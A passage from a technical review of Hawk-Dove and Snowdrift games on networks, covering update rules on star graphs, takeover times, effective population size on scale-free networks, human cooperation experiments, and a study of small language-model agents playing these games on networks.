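Nothing maintains coexistence on the ring. The descendants of a single hawk form one unbroken block, and only the hawks at its two ends compete with doves. A hawk at the end of the block has one hawk and one dove neighbour, and so does the dove next to it. Hawks have the advantage at every stage if r is above 0.5, and doves if it is below. This agrees with Ohtsuki and Nowak's limits for birth-death updating, 1/k and 1 − 1/k, which both equal 0.5 when each player has two neighbours (k = 2).

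### Four update rules

A modeller must also decide whether payoffs affect who reproduces or who dies. In *Evolutionary Games on Star Graphs Under Various Updating Rules*, Hadjichrysanthou, Broom and Rychtář (2011) compared all four combinations of this choice with the order of birth and death, on stars with up to 60 leaves. They used a prize of 4, a background fitness of 10 and, again, averaged payoffs.

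They say evolution favours hawks if a single hawk is more likely to take over a population of doves than a single dove is to take over a population of hawks. The table shows the value of r, calculated from their formulas, above which evolution favours hawks on a large star.

| Update rule | Payoffs affect | Limit in their example | Limit under weak selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | Births | 0.22 | 1/6 |
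| Birth-death | Deaths | 0.58 | 1/2 |
| Death-birth | Deaths | 0.33 | 1/4 |
| Death-birth | Births | 0.58 | 1/2 |
| Any of the four, on a complete graph | – | 0.53 | 1/2 |

Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues write that the limit under weak selection is 1/2 for all four rules. Expanding their formulas for small payoffs confirms this for only two of the rules. The value of 1/4 for death-birth updating with payoffs affecting deaths also matches what Maciejewski and colleagues found for imitation on a star with averaged payoffs.

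The usual form of death-birth updating, in which payoffs affect births, helps doves on regular networks where each node has few neighbours, but gives them almost no help on a star. When a leaf dies, the centre's offspring replaces it without competition. Payoffs therefore matter only when the centre dies, which happens in one step out of n + 1 on a star with n leaves.

Chance therefore dominates under death-birth updating. A single hawk's chance of taking over is at most about 2.2/(n + 1) in the example, or 3.6% with 60 leaves, and it shrinks as the star grows. Nearly half of this chance comes from cases where the hawk starts at the centre, although only one start in n + 1 is there. Under birth-death updating, as long as evolution favours hawks, the chance approaches 39% as the star grows if payoffs affect births, and 14% if they affect deaths. On a large star, it drops abruptly to almost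 zero once r falls below the limit.

### How long a takeover takes

Birth-death updating makes takeovers on a star slow. A mutant on a leaf is safe until the centre reproduces and its offspring lands on that leaf. Even a mutant that can never reproduce survives about 3,400 steps on average on a star of 60 players, compared with 59 on a complete graph. For types with constant fitness, Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues found that the absorption time on a star grows roughly as n² ln n under birth-death updating but only in proportion to n under death-birth updating. Birth-death updating was also slower in most cases of their Hawk-Dove example.

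Yet the star is sometimes faster than the complete graph. Broom and colleagues found that absorption times on a large complete graph peaked when the injury cost was about twice the prize (r = 0.5). At that ratio, a population that started with one dove among hawks took longer to reach absorption on the complete graph than on the star. The complete graph is slow because payoffs keep pushing the population back to an even mixture. Delays on the star arise because many steps replace a player with offspring of the same strategy, which leaves the population unchanged.

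Voelkl (2010), in *The 'Hawk-Dove' Game and the Speed of the Evolutionary Process*, tested whether the slow evolution seen on the star also occurs on more realistic networks, built from grooming records of 81 primate groups. A player's fitness was the sum of its payoffs plus a background fitness. Updating was birth-death, and offspring were more likely to replace a neighbour to which the parent had a stronger link. Evolution was slower on more irregular networks. Differences in the number of grooming partners explained between 71% and 76% of the variation in speed, and differences in the total strength of players' links added almost nothing to the explanation.

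Voelkl obtained nearly the same percentages for injury costs of 2 and 13 and for types with constant fitness. This suggests that the slowing comes mainly from the networks and the update rule. In small groups, the pressure towards coexistence is probably too weak to lengthen the waiting time much.

### Where new strategies appear

Most of these comparisons place the first hawk or dove on a random node. But if new strategies arise through copying mistakes, some nodes produce more of them than others. Maciejewski and colleagues show that relying on fixation probabilities alone can then lead to the wrong conclusion about which strategy evolution favours.

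In a star of doves who sum their payoffs in the common form of the game, the centre earns far more than any leaf. Leaves therefore copy the centre almost every time they compare payoffs, while the centre hardly ever copies a leaf. As a result, a copying mistake nearly always puts the first hawk on a leaf, where its chance of taking over is low. With 100 leaves and a selection strength of 0.1, the chance that the first hawk appears at the centre is less than one in a million. But mistakes are up to twice as frequent as in an all-hawk population, where everyone earns 0 and players copy only half the time.

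The right comparison multiplies each strategy's fixation probability by the rate at which its mutants appear. On a star with five leaves, evolution favours doves up to r = 0.45, but comparing fixation probabilities alone would put the limit at about 0.6. Under weak selection, the effects of where and how often mutations occur cancel out, so placing each mutant on a random node would also give the correct limit.

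Maciejewski and colleagues' limits for weak selection also cover smaller stars, which are less favourable to doves than very large ones. Evolution favours doves if:

- averaged payoffs: r < (n − 1)/(4n)
- summed payoffs: r < n(n − 1)/(n² + 4n − 1).

The published version of the second formula has n + 1 in place of n − 1. This is apparently a misprint, because the limit has to be zero with a single leaf, when both players are in the same position. With 60 leaves, the limit for summed payoffs is about 0.92, compared with 1 on a very large star.

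Judging whether a new strategy does better than chance also requires a different benchmark. The usual benchmark is 1/N, but in a population of doves with summed payoffs, players have unequal influence even before a hawk appears. Maciejewski and colleagues instead use the chance that a particular resident's strategy would have spread to everyone, averaged over the places where mistakes occur. For large populations and weak selection, this gives the following ranges, with the standard well-mixed result for comparison.

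| Population | A single dove does better than chance | A single hawk does better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | r < 2/3 | r > 1/3 |
| Star, averaged payoffs | r < 1/3 | r > 1/6 |
| Star, summed payoffs | Every r | r > 2/3 |

The ranges overlap because each strategy has an advantage when rare. A single dove can therefore be more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone, even where evolution favours hawks, as in Zhang and colleagues' scale-free network example.

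Where mistakes occur also depends on the payoff scale. With the original Hawk-Dove payoffs, hawks lose points in every fight, so the centre of an all-hawk star has the lowest total. If selection is strong enough, the centre copies leaves far more readily than they copy it, so most new doves appear at the centre.

### Hubs and the effective population size

Sabsovich and colleagues studied waiting times on scale-free networks, with simulations of up to 160,000 players. To keep the mathematics manageable, they made fitness depend on the share of cooperators in the whole population. Hubs therefore have no payoff advantage, and the network does not change the balance between cooperators and defectors. It can change only the size of the fluctuations around that balance and the time until a fluctuation eliminates one of the two strategies.

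In their death-first rule, a random player compares itself with a random neighbour and is more likely to give way to that neighbour's offspring if its own fitness is low. Under weak selection, the population then fluctuates as if it had only

N × (average degree)² / (average squared degree)

players. Unequal degrees reduce this effective size because a hub places offspring with many neighbours, so a chance event at one hub can change the strategies of a large part of the population.

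The formula gives a star an effective size of about 4, however many leaves it has. A star violates the formula's assumption that the degrees of neighbours are unrelated, but the result fits the quick and largely random takeovers on stars under death-birth updating. For the preferential-attachment networks of 10,000 players that Santos and Pacheco used, the effective size would be roughly 3,600. If the exponential part of the waiting time were a billion steps in a well-mixed population of 10,000, it would be about 2,000 steps on these networks.

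The reduction depends on how quickly high degrees become rare. If the number of players with k neighbours is proportional to k^(−ν), the effective size grows in proportion to N for ν above 3 and to N/ln N for ν = 3. For ν between 2 and 3, it grows as N^α, with

α = 2(ν − 2)/(ν − 1).

The logarithm of the waiting time then also grows as N^α, a pattern called a stretched exponential. At ν = 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8, α was 0.35, 0.68 and 0.87 in the simulations, close to the predicted 0.33, 0.67 and 0.89. Fluctuations during coexistence were also larger. At ν = 2.5, doubling the population multiplies the variance in the number of cooperators by about 2.5 instead of 2.

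The effect disappears under link dynamics, where either member of a chosen pair of neighbours may replace the other. A hub then has no built-in advantage or disadvantage, and the waiting time grows exponentially with N, as in a well-mixed population.

Assaf and Mobilia (2012), in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, had reported a stretched exponential for link dynamics too, based on Snowdrift simulations with 400 to 4,000 players and a matching theory. They withdrew this result in the 2017 paper, which they wrote with Sabsovich. The apparent effect came from the small size of the networks and vanished in larger ones. The 2012 theory had also assumed that a share of cooperators that gives hubs more weight was nearly constant, but under link dynamics the simple share is the one that changes slowly.

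The 2017 simulations of link dynamics picked a random player and then a random neighbour. Without selection, this is the same process as Brewster and colleagues' equal mixture of birth-death and death-birth steps, under which a type is equally likely to take over wherever it starts. Hubs should therefore not shorten coexistence under the equal mixture either, at least when selection is weak. Brewster and colleagues proved that takeover under this mixture takes at most about N⁵ steps for neutral types, but that limit does not apply to Hawk-Dove, where the advantage of being rare can make takeover exponentially slow.

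## Experiments with people and with language models

Most of the models so far assume that players copy more successful neighbours or reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. To find out how people behave, researchers have paid students to play Snowdrift and Hawk-Dove in pairs, in small groups or on networks whose links the students chose themselves. The largest experiment on fixed networks used the Prisoner's Dilemma. No comparable experiment appears to have tested Snowdrift on a large fixed network with unequal degrees.

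### Snowdrift in pairs and small groups

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007), 96 students at the University of Lausanne played in anonymous pairs for 12 rounds, without being told when the game would end. Half the pairs played Snowdrift and half played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Snowdrift, a student earned 300 if only the other student shovelled, 200 if both shovelled, 100 if only they shovelled and 0 if nobody did, which corresponds to r = 0.5. Students cooperated 48% of the time in Snowdrift and 29% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

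The 48% cooperation rate is close to the predicted 1 − r, or 50%. This is weak support for the theory, because students who tossed a coin would also have cooperated half the time. An experiment at r = 0.2 or 0.8 would have been a better test.

The payoffs suggest that most pairs did not coordinate. Both students could have averaged 200 per round by taking turns to shovel or by always sharing the work. They averaged about 145, which means nobody shovelled in roughly 27% of rounds. Two people who decide independently and each cooperate 48% of the time would both fail to shovel just as often.

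Kümmerli and colleagues also looked for two strategies known from the Prisoner's Dilemma. A Tit-for-Tat player repeats its opponent's last move, while a Pavlov player keeps its own move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. To tell them apart, they checked what students did after defecting against a cooperator, when Tit-for-Tat would cooperate and Pavlov would defect again. Of the 48 Snowdrift players, 12 resembled Tit-for-Tat and 17 resembled Pavlov. Both groups earned more than the other 19.

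In Snowdrift, this test cannot distinguish Pavlov from best response, because defecting again is also the best reply to a cooperator. The two strategies differ after mutual cooperation, when Pavlov cooperates again and best response defects. Across both games, students classed as Pavlov players cooperated after mutual cooperation much less often than Pavlov requires, so some of the 17 may have been playing best response.

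Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, studied groups of five in which everyone played everyone else. Their experiments without punishment used eight sessions of 20 students at Wenzhou University and six cost-to-benefit ratios. Cooperation fell as the ratio rose. Groups most often had three cooperators at a ratio of 0.2 and one at 0.8. About a fifth of the groups at 0.8 had none.

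Best response would lead to four cooperators at a ratio of 0.2, and to one or two at 0.8, depending on whether the ratio means r or c/b. The students thus responded to the payoffs in the expected direction but cooperated less than best responders would at the low ratio. They also switched choices often between rounds, apparently about a third of them at the lowest ratio and a fifth at the highest. The experiment could not test copying, because students saw only their own choices and payoffs.

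### Hawk-Dove with self-chosen links

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Ott (2012), in *Forward-looking behavior in Hawk–Dove games in endogenous networks*, let participants change both their strategy and their links at any moment. A later experiment, which Berninghaus, Schosser and Vogt (2013) describe in *Equilibrium Selection under Limited Control*, used groups of six and the following payoffs for each link:

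| A player's encounter | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Hawk meets dove | 80 |
| Dove meets dove | 60 |
| Dove meets hawk | 40 |
| Hawk meets hawk | 20 |

Either player could create a link by paying 50, and each player used the same strategy against all its partners. Rescaling the payoffs gives r = 0.5.

If the game is played only once, a group in equilibrium has at least three hawks, although its total payoff is highest with one hawk or none. Hawks do not link to each other, because the 20 points a hawk would earn from the link would not cover its cost. A group of three hawks and three doves therefore has 12 links and earns 840 points in total, while six doves with all 15 links earn 1,050.

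According to Berninghaus, Schosser and Vogt, participants in the 2012 experiment chose dove more often than the equilibrium predicts. The 2013 payoffs show why this can make sense. Suppose all six players are doves, and one of them pays for two of its five links while its partners pay for the other three. This player earns 200 and would immediately earn 300 by switching to hawk. But the three partners would then each be paying 50 for a link that earns them only 40, so they would probably drop it. To keep all five partners, the new hawk would have to pay for every link, which would leave it with 150, so a player who anticipates this stays a dove.

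Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Ott found evidence of such foresight. When deciding whether to switch from hawk to dove, participants seemed to consider how others would change their links. But they usually took a quick profit when one was tempting.

In the 2013 experiment, groups reached efficient outcomes only if players adjusted their strategies before their links. This fits the idea that the threat of losing partners discourages players from choosing Hawk, since the threat works only if others can still change their links after seeing a player's choice. Berninghaus, Schosser and Vogt also cite an experiment by Tsvetkova and Buskens in which both players had to agree to a link. Participants there alternated between the two roles so that everyone earned the same.

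These experiments show that being able to choose partners can help doves. They offer little evidence about fixed networks, where a dove has to keep playing against a neighbour who switches to hawk.

### The large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment

The best evidence on fixed networks comes from Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, and placed 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a heterogeneous network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In each round, students chose a single action to play against all their neighbours. With each neighbour, a student earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing if the neighbour defected.

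The students first played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours. Cooperation began at about 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then fell slowly to about 30%. Levels of cooperation over time were almost identical on the two networks. In a further 59 rounds, the researchers gave every student new neighbours each round, and cooperation was low from the start. On the heterogeneous network, students with many neighbours did not clearly cooperate more or less than others, although there were too few such students to measure this precisely.

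The students did not seem to copy successful neighbours. They could see what their neighbours had earned per link, but payoff differences did not predict their next choice. That choice depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and what the student had just done. After cooperating, students were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were less likely to cooperate and responded weakly to their neighbours, if anything cooperating less when more neighbours cooperated. Researchers call this behaviour moody conditional cooperation. Some students nearly always cooperated, and others nearly always defected.

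Several of the same researchers had predicted the result in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). They simulated players who behaved as people had in earlier experiments, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as under random mixing. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), Grujić, Röhl and colleagues analysed the decisions of 400 players in Prisoner's Dilemma games on small lattices, with either fixed or changing neighbours. They also concluded that the way people update their strategies does not promote cooperation in networks.

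### Would people behave the same way in Snowdrift?

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues say that other social dilemmas still need testing. The payoffs in their experiment lie on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, because a player facing a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. Refusing to cooperate with defectors therefore doesn't lower a player's payoff. In Snowdrift it does. At r = 0.6, a player with four defecting neighbours earns 1.6 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. A player surrounded by cooperators, meanwhile, earns more by defecting. Conditional cooperation goes against the best reply in both cases, so people may abandon it in Snowdrift.

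The experiment was also a weak test of the advantage that doves have on scale-free networks in simulations. That advantage comes largely from the high total payoffs of hubs, but the students saw their neighbours' payoffs only per link, so even those who wanted to copy the richest neighbour could not see a hub's larger total. The best-connected student also had only 16 neighbours, compared with about 200 for the largest hub in Santos and Pacheco's simulations.

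Still, the finding that people ignored payoffs is a serious problem for models based on copying. If Snowdrift players also respond only to what their neighbours do, whether by conditional cooperation or by best response, a hub's high payoff does not help its strategy spread.

Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, used the rules observed in cooperation experiments to predict behaviour on any network. If people respond to the fraction of neighbours who cooperate, about 35% cooperate regardless of the network. If they respond to the number of cooperating neighbours, each additional neighbour raises cooperation by about 0.6 percentage points. Both predictions are based on behaviour in a different game, so the figures do not apply to Snowdrift.

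Another part of their theory does apply. It covers players who usually change strategy for reasons unrelated to the game, but sometimes copy a neighbour under the pairwise comparison rule. With summed payoffs and weak selection, their condition for doves to outnumber hawks becomes, in the common form of Snowdrift,

r < (κ − 1) / (2(κ + 1)).

Here κ is halfway between the average degree and the average degree of players' neighbours. On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, the limit is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the same copying rule when random changes are rare. Frequent random changes break up groups of doves, but a hawk still profits from its game with the dove that may copy it.

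Unequal degrees raise κ because hubs are neighbours of many players. If the average degree is 4 and players' neighbours have 12 links on average, κ is 8 and the limit rises to 0.39. Hubs therefore help doves somewhat, but the limit remains below the well-mixed value of 0.5. This case is worth considering because Jiang and colleagues observed frequent switching, although some of those switches were probably responses to the game.

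### Language models as players

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) replaced human players with 50 agents running LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model. Each agent received a description of one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. In every round, it chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. Its prompt included its past games with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and the share of its own neighbours that had cooperated in the previous round, but not the neighbours' payoffs.

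The main experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Qiu also ran Snowdrift for 20 rounds on four networks. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, which correspond to r = 2/3.

| Network | Reported cooperation rate | Average payoff per round | Cooperative choices (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours | 0.568 | 11.14 | 75% |
| Small-world, 10% rewired | 0.480 | 10.55 | 68% |
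| Small-world, 50% rewired | 0.440 | 10.13 | 64% |
| Scale-free | 0.503 | 10.05 | 67–69% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reported rate is the share of links on which both agents cooperate. The Snowdrift figures probably use the same definition, so they are not directly comparable with 1 − r. The last column gives an estimate of the share of individual choices that were cooperative. Two Snowdrift players earn 6 points between them unless both defect, so we can work out how often both defected from the average payoff. By this estimate, the agents' cooperation rate was about twice the 33% expected in a well-mixed population.

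The regular network had the most cooperation, and the scale-free network had the second-highest reported rate. The regular network also had the lowest clustering coefficient of the four networks, at 0.09, which contradicts Qiu's suggestion that its high clustering protects groups of cooperators. The small-world network with 10% rewiring had the highest coefficient, at 0.34. The regular network was apparently a random regular graph rather than a lattice, so the comparison does not show that adding shortcuts to a lattice reduces cooperation.

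The differences between networks may also be partly due to chance. Qiu reports one set of Snowdrift results but repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with three random seeds. Cooperation on the regular network ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 across the seeds, a wider spread than the gap between any two networks in Snowdrift. The regular network had the most cooperation with every seed, but with another small model, Gemma, the scale-free network had the most cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

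The agents' assigned personalities had a large effect on cooperation. In pairs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rate was 49% with personality descriptions and 7% without any personality information. Giving a cooperative personality to the hubs, the best-connected tenth of agents on a scale-free network, raised the reported rate from 44% to 68%, while a competitive one lowered it to 28%. Part of this effect is direct, because the hubs themselves play in many of the games. Qiu reports the hub experiment only for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

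Letting agents choose separately for each neighbour also makes the network matter much less in Snowdrift. In the standard model, a player with both hawk and dove neighbours has to use one strategy against all of them. Qiu's agents could yield to one neighbour and exploit another, so each link was almost a separate two-player game. The main connection between these games was a sentence in the prompt about how many neighbours had cooperated. When Qiu removed that sentence from the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt, cooperation fell to between 0.23 and 0.25 on all four networks, and the differences between them almost disappeared.
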